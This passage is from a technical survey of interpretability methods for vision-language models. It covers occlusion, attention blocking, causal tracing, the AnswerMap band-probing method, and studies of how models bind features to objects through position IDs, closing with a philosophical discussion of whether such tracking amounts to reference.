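| Right mug hidden | Yes | No |
| Both mugs hidden | No | No |
| Left mug only | Yes | No |
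| Right mug only | Yes | No |

For the first question, either mug alone is sufficient. Occluding one mug at a time would therefore leave both blank on the heatmap, even though the answer depends entirely on the pair. For the second question, both mugs are necessary.

Real models have this kind of redundancy too. InternVL3.5 receives each picture twice, as a small overview and as enlarged tiles. According to Schaumlöffel and colleagues, deleting an object's tokens from the overview lowers accuracy at naming the object by 9.5 percentage points, deleting them from the tiles lowers it by 6.6, and deleting them from both lowers it by 50.1. A researcher who deleted them from only one version at a time would conclude that they hardly mattered.

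A model's components can also compensate for each other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup attention heads, which take over when a researcher disables the heads that normally perform a task. They cite a finding that the backup heads restore about 70% of the lost effect, which makes the original heads look much less important than they are.

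If a model says "that mug is chipped" about the photograph with two chipped mugs, and gives the same answer when either one is removed, these tests give no reason to think that "that mug" refers to the left mug rather than the right.

### Blocking attention to chosen tokens

Attention blocking leaves the photograph unchanged and stops some tokens from attending to others. The researcher sets the chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. In the earlier three-token example, blocking the chipped mug raises the weight on the intact mug from 0.24 to 0.73 and the weight on the word "mug" from 0.09 to 0.27. The output moves from (7.1, 2.9) to about (1.3, 8.7). Because blocking the chipped mug also triples the weight on the intact one, a changed answer could come partly from that increase.

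*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) extends this method from text to images. Visual information can also reach the answer through the words of the question, so the choice of which tokens to cut off from the image matters. *What's in the Image?* (2024) compares three blocks: one between the image and the words of the answer, one between the image and the words of the question, and one covering both.

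Neo and colleagues stopped the final position, where the model predicts its next word, from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours. With attention blocked in every layer, the model kept 67% of its performance, whereas replacing the same tokens left only 13% of its answers correct. Much of the information about the object had probably reached the final position through other tokens. Blocking attention only in layers 1 to 10 had no effect, while blocking it only in layers 15 to 24 left the model with 82% of its performance.

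The important layers differ between models and between experiments. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues stopped every token after the image from attending to the object, this did the most damage at the early to middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 and the middle to late layers of InternVL3.5.

Researchers can also block only certain attention heads. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, picked the 100 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B that attended most to the region a prompt was about, and blocked them from the whole image. When they picked the heads using attention from all the words in prompts like "Find the truck", blocking them lowered the probability of a correct answer on a separate test by about 0.12. Blocking any of 250 random groups of heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect. When they picked the heads using attention from only the last token of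 the prompt, blocking them did no more damage than blocking random heads.

Kadir and Sonntag also tried steering, which forces the chosen heads to attend to one region, to see whether the model's answer changes to match. Random heads steered the model about as well as the chosen ones. Individual random groups scored from −0.34 to 0.84, where zero means no effect. A researcher who used only one random group as a control could have concluded that the chosen heads were very special or completely useless, depending on which group was drawn.

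### Causal tracing in the vision encoder

Causal tracing uses activation patching to ask which internal states can restore an answer that damage to the input has destroyed. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, apply it to CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text and whose vision encoder LLaVA-1.5 uses. They compare the model's scores for the original picture (the clean run), for a damaged version (the corrupted run), and for the damaged version with one image token's activation at one layer copied from the clean run (the patched run). The effect of that token is

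Γ = (s_patched − s_corrupted) / (s_clean − s_corrupted)

where each s is the score from one run. If the clean score is 0.30, the corrupted score 0.20 and the patched score 0.25, then Γ is 0.5, and restoring this one token has recovered half of what the damage took away.

Kumar S and colleagues compared each image token's Γ with how much its patch overlapped the object mentioned in the text. Over 100 samples, the correlation was only 0.062. It was also low in six larger models, ranging from −0.02 to 0.09. They conclude that image tokens with a strong effect often lie outside the object.

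Their measure of overlap weakens this conclusion. It divides the area that the patch and the object's box share by the total area they cover, so a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. In their main example, they treat a token with a Γ of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049 as evidence of a mismatch, but that token could be in the middle of the object. Other influential tokens with no overlap are better evidence.

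A token on the wall can strongly affect the score even if the model didn't use the wall, because by the later layers the token may hold information about the mug. Restoring one token at a time also tests whether that token is sufficient by itself. If the information about a mug is spread over twelve tokens, each may have a small Γ, although deleting all twelve would ruin the answer. The results therefore don't contradict those of Neo and colleagues, who replaced whole groups of tokens.

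Results also depend on how researchers corrupt the picture. The correlation for Qwen-2.5 was 0.09 with one kind of corruption and 0.03 with another, and Kumar S and colleagues call their evidence from the larger models preliminary. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching only finds states that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Painting out one mug leaves the rest of a photograph mostly unchanged, unlike adding noise to all of it. Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed the object from the picture, then copied the output of one attention head at a time from a run on the original into a run on the edited version. They found that a few heads accounted for most of the effect.

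### AnswerMap: asking about one strip at a time

*AnswerMap*, from September 2026, builds a map out of isolation tests. It cuts the picture into K horizontal and K vertical bands and shows the model each band alone, with a question such as "Is the chipped mug in this band?" The value of a band is the probability the model gives to "yes" as opposed to "no", which comes from the scores z for these two words:

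p = e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no))

The method then multiplies the value of each row by the value of each column, an operation called the outer product. Suppose the rows of a 3 by 3 map have the values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and the columns 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2.

| | Left (0.1) | Middle (0.8) | Right (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top (0.9) | 0.09 | **0.72** | 0.18 |
| Centre (0.2) | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Bottom (0.1) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

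The peak is in the top middle cell, where a high-confidence row crosses a high-confidence column. *AnswerMap* then computes an answer from the map with a fixed rule, called a read-out. One read-out takes the maximum, here 0.72, as a measure of how strongly the model detects the object anywhere in the image. Another subtracts the smallest value from every cell, then averages the cells' positions, weighted by the remaining values. Here it gives a point 2.1 columns across and 1.3 rows down, near the centre of the peak cell.

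An 8 by 8 map takes 16 questions instead of the 65 runs that occlusion needs. The method needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also works on commercial models that make these available. But the bands can't be too thin, because the model has to recognise the object from one band. The map matched the model's own pointing much less well with 40 bands in each direction than with six.

Asking fewer questions causes a problem when there are two objects. Suppose one chipped mug is at the top left and another is at the bottom right, so the rows have the values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, and so do the columns.

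| | Left (0.9) | Middle (0.1) | Right (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top (0.9) | **0.81** (mug) | 0.09 | **0.81** (empty) |
| Centre (0.1) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Bottom (0.9) | **0.81** (empty) | 0.09 | **0.81** (mug) |

The map has four equal peaks, two of them on empty table. Mugs in the other two corners would produce the same map. The averaging read-out would give the centre of the picture, where there is no mug either. *AnswerMap* also multiplies the maps from grids of different sizes, which sharpens a peak but can't remove the false ones, because the combined map is still a row profile times a column profile.

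### The two tests of AnswerMap

In the agreement test, the model points at the object, and the test checks whether that point falls where the map is high. The score is an AUC, like AUROC, so 0.5 is chance. On 800 descriptions of objects in photographs, Qwen3-VL-4B's map scored 0.85 with 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 grids combined, and 0.82 with a single 8 by 8 grid. Attention scored 0.38 and occlusion 0.65. When the bands came from a blank picture or a different photograph, the score fell to about chance.

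Agreement shows that two ways of asking the model where something is give similar results, but not that the model used that place to answer some other question. The deletion test comes closer to showing this by counting how many correct answers change when the eight highest-scoring cells of an 8 by 8 map are covered in grey. TextVQA consists of questions about text in pictures, and GQA of questions about objects and their relations.

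| Basis for choosing the deleted cells | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap* | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Attention | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 8.2% | 4.5% |

*AnswerMap* clearly finds regions that matter, but its lead over occlusion is much less certain. On the three other models in the study, that lead was under one percentage point on TextVQA, so the main advantage of *AnswerMap* is that it needs a quarter as many runs as occlusion.

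### Why the guarantee doesn't cover the original answer

Every band comes with the same question and nothing to show where it was in the picture. If the model tends to say "yes" to questions about chipped mugs, that tendency raises the values of all the bands and doesn't favor any one of them. Any peak in the map must therefore come from differences in what the bands show.

The model's original answer has no such protection. It came from a separate run, in which the model received the whole photograph with the question and might have ignored the photograph. Suppose the model said "yes, a mug is chipped" because people who ask usually have a chipped mug. When the researcher later asks about each strip, the model may still find the chip easily, and the map will peak in the right place. The map then shows that the model *can* find the chip, even though the chip played no part in the original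 answer.

*AnswerMap* reports that the height of a map's peak did not predict whether the model had needed the picture to answer the question (AUC 0.49).

A region can also matter to an answer without containing the object in question. Qwen3-VL-4B sometimes said an object was in the picture when it wasn't. Deleting the map's region reversed 69.5% of these false claims, compared with 41.0% of the true ones. If a model mistakes a bowl for a mug, its "yes" may depend heavily on the bowl. The test can then identify the bowl as something the model's words might refer to, but it doesn't show that they do.

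### How tests mislead

**Unnatural images.** Covering part of a picture also adds something to it. Dabkowski and Gal note that a classifier might mistake a green patch for grass and treat it as a sign of a giraffe. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports a similar objection to replacing activations with zeros or averages, which may be unlike anything the model normally computes. One remedy is to repeat the test with a different cover. *AnswerMap* got almost the same result on TextVQA with blur (54.0%) as with grey.

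Changing the cover doesn't remove every problem. Some TextVQA answers stayed the same when the researchers deleted the whole picture, so the model evidently didn't need the picture for them. But deleting only the region the map highlighted changed 22% of these answers, compared with 2.4% for a random region. A half-covered sign may have led the model to misread a word it would otherwise have guessed correctly. An answer can therefore change because the damaged region misled the model, even if the model hadn't relied on the intact region.

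The control region should be the same size as the region being tested, because hiding more of a picture does more damage wherever the hidden part is. In Neo and colleagues' experiment, replacing 40 random tokens removed the object from 2% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, and replacing 250 removed it from 24%. The control should also match the region's shape, since one solid block can hide a whole mug while the same number of scattered squares leaves most of it visible. In one of their tests, Kadir and Sonntag match both size and shape by arranging four pictures in a square and hiding either the one with the answer or one of the others.

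If a researcher tests all 36 layers of a model and reports the best, she has an 84% chance of at least one false positive, assuming the layers are independent and each has a 5% chance (1 − 0.95³⁶). She should choose the layer on one set of pictures, using the same measure she plans to report, and then report the result on another set. *AnswerMap* reports an attention score of 0.38 from what it calls the best layer, but the last layer scored 0.46, so the layer was apparently chosen by a different measure. The headline comparison therefore makes attention look worse than it would with the last layer's score, although even 0.46 is below chance and far below 0.85.

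**Agreement with human expectations.** A map can look right to people but misrepresent what the model used. Dabkowski and Gal imagine photographs in which only the polar bears have snow around them. A classifier could recognise every polar bear by the snow alone. An accurate map for that classifier would highlight the snow, but most people would prefer one that highlighted the bear. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares models' maps with where people look when they search a scene. A close match would show that a model's priorities resemble people's, but not that its answers depend on the places the map marks.

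### Checklist

1. Name the model, the question, the region and the answer that should change.
2. Ask the question without the image first, and set aside the answers that stay the same.
3. Before running the test, work out how many answers would change if the claim were true and the model had to guess.
4. Delete the region and, separately, isolate it. If other objects support the same answer, delete them together as well.
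5. Compare the result with many random regions of the same size and shape, or many random groups of heads from the same layers.
6. Repeat the test with another way of hiding the region.
7. Choose layers, heads and thresholds on different pictures from the ones in the final test.
8. Report the rate for the region, the rate for the controls and the uncertainty in the difference.

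## Evidence that models keep track of individual objects internally

Deleting the chipped mug from a photograph can show that a model's answer depends on that mug, but not how the model keeps the mug's colour, shape and damage separate from those of the other mugs on the table. Several research groups have looked for internal states that keep objects' properties separate in small vision-language models. They found vectors that mark an object's location regardless of its appearance. Swapping these vectors between objects changed the models' answers.

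### The binding problem

A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. A system that recorded only "red, blue, square, circle" couldn't tell the two pictures apart. The binding problem is how a system represents which features belong to the same object. People sometimes match features to the wrong object. For example, Treisman's distracted participants reported a red T when the T was green.

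A system could avoid the problem of binding features together by using a conjunctive code, which has a separate code for every combination of features. Six colours and six shapes would need 36 codes, and adding ten materials would raise the number to 360. A compositional code represents "red" the same way for every red thing, so it needs only 22 codes for the same features, but it also needs some way to bind each object's features together.

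Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's codes are mostly compositional. They showed the model one coloured shape at a time and measured how similar its vectors were for each pair of shapes. The similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern a compositional code would produce and at 0.63 with the pattern a conjunctive code would produce. When the model had to find a target among other shapes, it attended mainly to shapes that shared a feature with the target. For example, a model searching for a green T would attend to green Ls and red Ts. Haputhanthri and colleagues attribute the model's binding errors to this interference.

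Language models face the same problem in text. Given "Ana owns the white mug and Ben owns the blue one", a model has to connect each owner with the right mug. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found in 2023 that language models do this with binding IDs. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) describes binding IDs as vectors that the model adds to the tokens that belong together. A binding ID carries no information about Ana or the mug, and changing the IDs makes the model pair things wrongly in predictable ways.

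### Position IDs in Qwen2-VL-7B

Assouel and colleagues looked for a visual counterpart to binding IDs in Qwen2-VL-7B. They showed the model a picture of several coloured shapes and had it complete a caption that described all but one. With six shapes in the picture, the model's running vectors at the end of the caption first grouped by the location of the undescribed shape, most clearly in layers 19 and 20. In layers 23 to 27, they grouped by its colour and form. The model therefore seemed to locate the shape before retrieving what it looked like.

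They then used activation patching to find the attention heads responsible for each step. Suppose a picture has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption reads "This is an image with a red square and a". The next word should be "blue".

For the first step, Assouel and colleagues ran the model on a second picture in which the two shapes had changed places. The right answer is still "blue", but the blue circle is now on the left. If a head's output represents the location of the missing shape, copying that output into the run on the first picture should direct the model to the left, where the red square is in that picture. The heads that pushed the answer towards "red", which they call position ID heads, were mostly in layers 18 to 21.

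For the second step, the positions stayed the same, but a green triangle, for example, replaced the blue circle. A head that represents only location gives the same output for both pictures, so copying that output should change nothing. If a head has already retrieved the shape's features, copying its output should push the answer towards "green". These feature retrieval heads were mostly in layers 21 to 27, and they attended mainly to the image tokens of the shape the model was about to describe.

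### Exchanging two position IDs

If the retrieval heads find a shape by its location, the location should be part of the keys of its image tokens, since a head's weights depend on how well its query matches each key. Assouel and colleagues tested this with pictures of four shapes in a two-by-two grid and the prompt "In this image, the color of the [shape] is". For two locations A and B, they averaged the difference between the keys over many pictures:

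D = average of (key at B − key at A)

They then changed the keys K of the shapes at A and B in a new picture:

K′(A) = K(A) + D

K′(B) = K(B) − D

Different shapes appear at A and B in different pictures, so their features largely cancel out of D, which leaves the difference between the two locations.

In a simplified example, a red square is at A, on the left, and a blue circle is at B, on the right. The first two numbers of each key mark left and right, and the last two represent features. D is then (−1, 1, 0, 0). The prompt is a question about the square's colour, and the model has already located the square on the left, so the head's query is (4, 0, 0, 0).

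| Shape | Key before | Weight before | Key after | Weight after | What the value carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.88 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.12 | red |
| Blue circle | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.12 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.88 | blue |

After the exchange, the circle's key matches the query for "left", so the head draws mostly on the circle's value and the model wrongly answers "blue". The values haven't changed, and the square's tokens still carry "red".

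Exchanging the IDs in layers 21 to 28 made the model report the other shape's colour in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of locations. Exchanging them in every layer, or only in the layers before 21, was far less effective. The high rate is strong evidence that in its later layers this model finds a shape by its location and not by its colour or form, but it comes from a single model and very simple pictures.

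The model must first locate "the square". Assouel and colleagues place this step in earlier layers, where the model seems to attach a location to the words for a shape by matching the shape's features against the picture. Swapping the locations in the *values* of the image tokens in layers 5 to 15 also had a significant effect on the answers.

Weak position IDs could explain some of the model's binding errors. The model made more mistakes and had less distinct position IDs when the shapes shared many colours and forms. Assouel and colleagues replaced the running vector at the last token in layer 18 with the average vector from easier pictures where the missing shape was in the same place.

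| Grid | Few shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, vector replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 by 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, even though the new vector supplied the location of the missing shape. Some of the errors therefore probably arise after the model has located the shape.

### Who is left of whom?

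Questions about how two objects are arranged require a model to keep track of both. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) studied questions like "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?" The answer should reverse if the shapes swap places in the picture, or if the picture stays the same but the question asks where the triangle is relative to the square.

These paired tests show when a model favours one answer. Given a written description of the scene, the Vicuna language model that LLaVA-1.5 builds on nearly always answered "left" or "above". It got 50% of the single questions right but never got both questions in a pair right. With photographs, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B answered 89% of single questions correctly. It got both questions right in 81% of the pairs that swapped the objects' roles and 78% of the pairs that swapped their places. We would expect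 about 79% (0.89²) if the model's errors were independent, though Song and colleagues treat the drop from 89% as a sign of inconsistency.

To find out how models represent location, Song and colleagues recorded the running vectors at the words "blue square" and "green triangle" in the question. Each vector mixes information about what the object is with information about where it is. They removed the first kind by subtracting the average vector for all objects of the same type, wherever those objects were, and then averaged the remainders for each location:

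remainder = vector − average for that type of object

ID(left) = average remainder for objects on the left

For example, suppose the vector for a blue square is (5, 2) when the square is on the left and (5, −2) when it is on the right, and the vectors for a green triangle are (1, 2) and (1, −2). If each type is on the left half of the time, the averages are (5, 0) and (1, 0). Subtracting each type's average from its vectors leaves (0, 2) for either type on the left and (0, −2) for either type on the right, so the remainder no longer shows which object it came from.

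They then swapped the two objects' location IDs, without changing the picture or the question, by adding a multiple of ID(new) − ID(old) to the vectors at each object's words. In the example, adding (0, −4) to (5, 2) gives (5, −2), the vector for a blue square on the right. At the most effective layer, the swap reversed the preferred answer in 75.0% of cases for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, 93.8% for InternVL3.5-8B and 87.5% for Pixtral-12B.

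Song and colleagues repeated this with random directions of the same length, with shuffled IDs and with directions at right angles to the real ones. All of these reversed far fewer answers, so the reversals didn't come merely from disturbing the vectors. Reversal rates like 94% are also too high to be explained by the exchange erasing the location information and leaving the model to guess, because guessing between two possible answers would reverse only about half of them.

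The same kind of ID appears when a model reads a description of the scene instead of seeing an image. In that case, exchanging location IDs reversed up to 87% of the vision-language models' answers. For the language models they are built on, which were given only text, the figures were 47%, 65% and 46%. The two lower figures could be explained by the exchange merely erasing the locations, but the 65% suggests that a model can form location IDs without training on images. A location ID may therefore come from a text description, so finding one is not evidence that the model got the location from an image.

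The models also need to represent which of the two objects the question asks about. Song and colleagues found a separate direction for this. Moving the vectors against it made the models favour the right answer less, while moving them along it made answers to role-reversed questions about photographs slightly more consistent. For LLaVA-1.6, the share of question pairs with both answers right rose from 70.6% to 73.9%.

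A model's image tokens can also encode which object a query refers to. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that predicts from an object's image tokens whether the query refers to that object. When the query came before the image, the probe was near chance in the early layers and most accurate in the middle to late ones. It stayed at chance when there was no text, or when the text described all the objects without asking about one. Image tokens can encode this only if the query comes first, because tokens in these models attend only to earlier tokens. If the image comes first, the model has to encode that information elsewhere, such as in the tokens of the query.

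### Two sources of location information

The location information could come from the vision encoder, or the language model could work it out from the order of the image tokens. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found evidence for both in five models and concluded that the encoder is the main source.

One experiment used pictures of three coloured squares in a row or column and trained probes on the squares' tokens, just after the encoder, to predict each square's place. The probes were almost perfectly accurate on new pictures. They also classified the empty background by place. In a horizontal row, they gave the background above and below each square the same label as the square, such as "left", which divided the picture into vertical strips.

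Cui and colleagues then tested whether the models use these strips. Suppose one picture has a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, and a second picture has them swapped. They replaced the red square's tokens in the first picture with the red square's tokens from the second, and did the same for the blue square. The colours in the first picture stayed where they were, but each square's tokens now carried the location information for the opposite side. Copying only the squares' tokens didn't reliably change the model's answer, but copying the whole strips made it name the square on the wrong side.

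If someone asks which mug is to the left of the chipped one, the model may rely on location information stored in tokens for the bare table. Blanking only the mugs' tokens would leave some of that information in place. Even the strips may not contain all of it. In Song and colleagues' patching experiments, replacing all the image tokens reversed 63%, 69% and 51% of the three models' answers, averaged over layers, while replacing only the objects and their strips reversed 34%, 12% and 5%.

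To see what the language model contributes, Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's location information. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square that had been alone in the middle of a picture, and replaced the background with an empty one. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above chance (one third). Copying only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 now reversed the answers, so the language model had evidently formed its own location information at the squares.

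The importance of the background seems to conflict with the swap experiment, in which Assouel and colleagues changed only the shapes' own tokens in a model that both groups studied, but the two groups used different tasks. Cui and colleagues asked for a square by its position relative to another, whereas Assouel and colleagues named a shape and asked for its colour. Perhaps the strips help the model work out which location a question refers to, and the keys on the shape's own tokens then help it retrieve the features there.

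Schaumlöffel and colleagues disagree with Cui and colleagues about the main source of spatial information. In LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5, Schaumlöffel and colleagues could no longer read most image tokens' row and column accurately by the end of the vision encoder. Accuracy rose again inside the language model, peaking around layer 12 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 7 for InternVL3.5-8B. They conclude that the language model reconstructs the layout, partly from strong signals at the picture's four corners. However, Cui and colleagues studied other models, and their probes only had to distinguish three places, which is much easier than identifying an exact row and column. An encoder could lose the exact column and still preserve "left", "middle" and "right". *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) also cites a finding that spatial understanding relies more on the encoder's position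 encodings than on the language model's.

Cui and colleagues checked their conclusion on natural photographs by adding their probes' directions to every image token. Accuracy on left-right and above-below questions rose from 53% to 72% for Gemma-3-4B and from 60% to 82% for Qwen2-VL-2B. Random directions raised it only to 57% and 65%. The strength of the intervention could vary by picture in these tests, which favors the method. The gains persisted, however, when they chose the strength using separate pictures.

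It is less clear what the intervention strengthened. Directions learned from horizontal layouts corrected 33% of the failures on vertical questions, almost as many as directions learned from vertical layouts (35%). Cui and colleagues infer that the model uses one code for order in both kinds of layout. But the intervention might also have worked by giving layout in general more influence on the answer, without helping the model locate any particular object more accurately.

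### Drawing a box around an object

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also asked models for the coordinates of a box around an object. When they copied some of the object's tokens at random into the area around it, the predicted box grew to cover that whole area, even though an eye could now be below a mouth. They compare the object's tokens to a container that sets the limits of the box regardless of how its contents are arranged.

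LLaVA-1.5-7B appears to make little use of how the tokens inside an object are arranged. Shuffling those tokens left its score for boxes at 35.3%, whereas shuffling the whole picture reduced it to 1.9%. InternVL3.5-8B, the more accurate model, evidently does use the arrangement, because shuffling the tokens inside the object cut its score from 72.6% to 37.7%.

Shuffling all the image tokens hardly affected either model's ability to name the objects, and LLaVA's score rose slightly. A correct answer to "What is on the table?" is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept track of where each object is.

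### Pointing with coordinates

Some developers train models to give each object's coordinates when mentioning it. Asked to count the boats in a photograph, such a model writes a pair of coordinates for each boat and then the total. A reader can use the coordinates to check which boats the model has counted. Haputhanthri and colleagues investigated whether the coordinates also correspond to something inside Molmo-7B, an open model trained this way.

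As Molmo wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention concentrated on one object at a time. The centre of its attention was closest to the written coordinates in layer 19. Haputhanthri and colleagues then replaced the attention map for one point with the map for another, which made the model more likely to write the second point's coordinates. This effect was also strongest in layer 19, where they traced it to a few attention heads they call search heads. Unlike many of the heatmap studies, this experiment shows by intervention that Molmo's attention helps determine which object it points to.

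The model also keeps a record of its progress. Suppose it was pointing to six boats in order. If the researchers gave it the attention map for the fifth boat when it was about to point to the second, it pointed to the fifth and then the sixth, skipping the boats in between. If they gave it the map for the second boat when it was about to point to the fifth, it pointed to the second again, but then returned to the fifth instead of continuing from the third. Its next step therefore depends on both where it last attended and how far it has already got.

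Haputhanthri and colleagues report that training other models to point eliminated their binding errors on tasks such as counting and visual search, and helped them with kinds of scenes that weren't in their training. The researchers compare pointing to the way people avoid confusing similar objects by attending to one at a time.

### Encoded but not used

A model can have an object's location in its activations and still give the wrong answer. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested when this information affects the answer. The researchers asked ten open models which quarter of a photograph an object was in, with the options A to D. For each quarter, they averaged the running vectors at the object's name in the question. They then added five times the difference between two of these averages to try to move the model's answer from one quarter to the other. They measured how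 often the answer moved to the intended quarter, minus how often it did so when they added a random vector of the same length.

The intervention had almost no effect in any model up to about layer 8. The effect appeared in the middle and deeper layers, where it reached 16 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 32.5 in Janus-Pro-7B, the largest figure. Earlier research had found location directions in early layers. Wang and Xu did not repeat that measurement, but they rely on it to conclude that models encode locations well before the locations can influence the answer.

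The effect also depended on the prompt. When Wang and Xu added "Let's think step by step", it fell to 0.6 points or less in eight of the ten models. But they measured the effect by comparing the scores of the letters A to D as the next token, and a model that is about to reason wouldn't normally begin with one of those letters. To check this, they repeated the intervention in three models at the point where the model wrote its answer, and it again raised the score of the intended letter in all three. In another check, they let the models finish their reasoning, and the intervention lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points in three models that otherwise did well with this prompt. So the location information often still affected the answer the model gave after reasoning.

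The delay doesn't explain everything. Prompts that told the model to describe where it saw the object also delayed the final letter, yet the immediate effect remained positive in all ten models. For Janus, Wang and Xu report that such a prompt increased the effect almost sixfold, from 6.9 to 40.3 points. Both figures come from the layer where the descriptive prompt did best. The prompt that asked only for a letter reached 32.5 points at its own best layer, so the real increase is much smaller.

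The results for Janus also show that an effect on the next token may not carry over to a model's written answers. When Wang and Xu let Janus generate a full response, the same kind of intervention didn't change its accuracy at all. When the prompt asked only for the letter, though, steering towards wrong quarters lowered accuracy by 8 to 21 points in nine of the ten models.

### Small models and simple scenes

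All of these experiments need access to a model's internal activations, so they use open models, which are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

| Study | Main models | Pictures | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assouel and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | Coloured shapes on a grid | Colour and shape |
| Song and colleagues | Three, 7 to 12 billion parameters | Two or three coloured shapes; photographs for some tests | Left, right, above, below |
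| Cui and colleagues | Five, 2 to 12 billion | Three items in a line; photographs as a check | Which item is beside another |
| Haputhanthri and colleagues | Molmo-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Photographs and arrays of shapes | Counting and search |
| Wang and Xu | Ten, 4 to 32 billion | Photographs | Which quarter; colour |

The patching experiments of Cui and colleagues and of Song and colleagues also leave out questions the model got wrong, so they show how it reaches right answers but not how often it works this way. Few of the questions concern depth or distance, though objects in a kitchen photograph partly hide each other and vary in size.

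In the experiments that exchange location information, each object has its own colour or shape. Four identical white mugs would be a harder test, because a model could tell them apart only by location. The counting experiments with Molmo come closest to this test, because the model has to count several objects of one kind without counting any twice.

These pictures are also all still, so they can't show whether a model's record of a mug would stay with the mug if someone moved it. To test this, researchers could show a model a video of two mugs that are identical except for a chip in one. In the video, someone turns the chipped mug so that the chip faces the wall, then swaps the two mugs. The researchers would then ask the model which mug is chipped. A model that had recorded only the chip's original location would choose the wrong mug.

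## Whether tracking an object internally amounts to referring to it

Position IDs affect a model's answers, but they may only mark places in the picture, not the objects in those places. Tests on videos could settle this if the objects moved, looked alike or were partly hidden.

### Sense and reference in the residual stream

Frege pointed out that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, yet astronomers had to discover that the morning star is the evening star. He concluded that an expression has a sense, which is a way of presenting something, as well as a referent.

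Paperno proposes looking for both sense and referent inside a model, based on his experiments with Song and Gatt. An object's position ID stays the same when the question reverses the roles of two objects but changes when the objects swap places, so Paperno treats it as a property of the referent. The role direction, which marks the object the question asks about, changes with the question and not with the scene, so he treats it as part of the sense.

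Song and colleagues made sure that the role direction didn't just reflect word order. They averaged it over two wordings that mention the shapes in opposite orders, and its effect on the answers held for both. Another of Paperno's observations is weaker evidence. Copying the image tokens' states between two runs whose questions reverse the roles has no effect. But the image comes before the question, so those states are identical in both runs, and copying them would have no effect whatever they represented.

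Location and colour are both properties of a mug, and a description can use either. "The mug on the left" presents the mug by its location, so a vector for "left" could just as well belong to the sense. Position IDs also appear when a model reads a written description of shapes, and the model would presumably form the same IDs if the shapes didn't exist. A sense can lack a referent, as "the largest prime number" does.

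Paperno could reply that the model's running vector at "blue square" contains the shape's features as well as its position ID, and that the whole vector works like an object file. It might, but features plus a location are still only a description, "the blue square on the left", unless the combination keeps tracking the same square when the square moves.

Paperno also asks whether a model fixes the referent before the sense. Older programs for generating descriptions did. Robert Dale and Ehud Reiter's 1995 algorithm starts with a given object, goes through its properties in a fixed order and keeps each one that rules out at least one other object. For a chipped white mug among intact white mugs, it would skip "white" and keep "chipped".

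To test models, Paperno would show the same red circle with different neighbours, so that "the circle" is enough in one picture and "the red circle" is necessary in another. He would then check whether the circle's location becomes readable in an earlier layer than the choice of words. If it does, the model selects a target before it selects a description, though the target could still be a place rather than the circle itself.

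### A place or an object?

On the place reading, a position ID works like the description "whatever is at the top left". On the object reading, it stands for one particular thing, and the location is only how the model currently finds that thing.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes two principles that most theories of mental content rely on: a state represents something because it carries information about it, or because the system uses the state to deal with it. Probes test whether a state carries the information, interventions test whether the system uses the state, and position IDs do well on both tests. But in a still picture, information about the top left is also information about the mug there, and an answer that depends on one depends on the other, so these tests don't show whether a position ID represents the place or the mug.

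The two readings differ on what counts as an error. Suppose someone swaps two mugs, and the model's ID for the chipped one, which was on the left, still marks the left position. On the object reading, the model has lost track of the chipped mug, but on the place reading it has made no error, because there is still a mug on the left.

Five conditions bear on whether an internal state refers to an object:

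- It stays with the object when the object moves.
- It distinguishes the object from an identical twin.
- It joins two visible parts of one half-hidden object.
- The model can use it in reasoning, and not only in one routine.
- It has the function of tracking the object.

Only cases involving movement, twins and half-hidden objects directly separate the two readings. A state's function and its use in reasoning matter because a state could follow an object perfectly, as a motion sensor might, without being part of any thought about it.

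### Following an object through a video

The evidence on movement is indirect and mostly discouraging. Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, tested 15 models on simulated scenes. Almost all were close to guessing at distinguishing motion paths, though they were fairly good at detecting motion. A model can detect motion from a few frames, but to identify a path it must connect an object's positions across all the frames. Newer models in the study, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, were much better at static tasks like relative position, but hardly better at judging how long events lasted.

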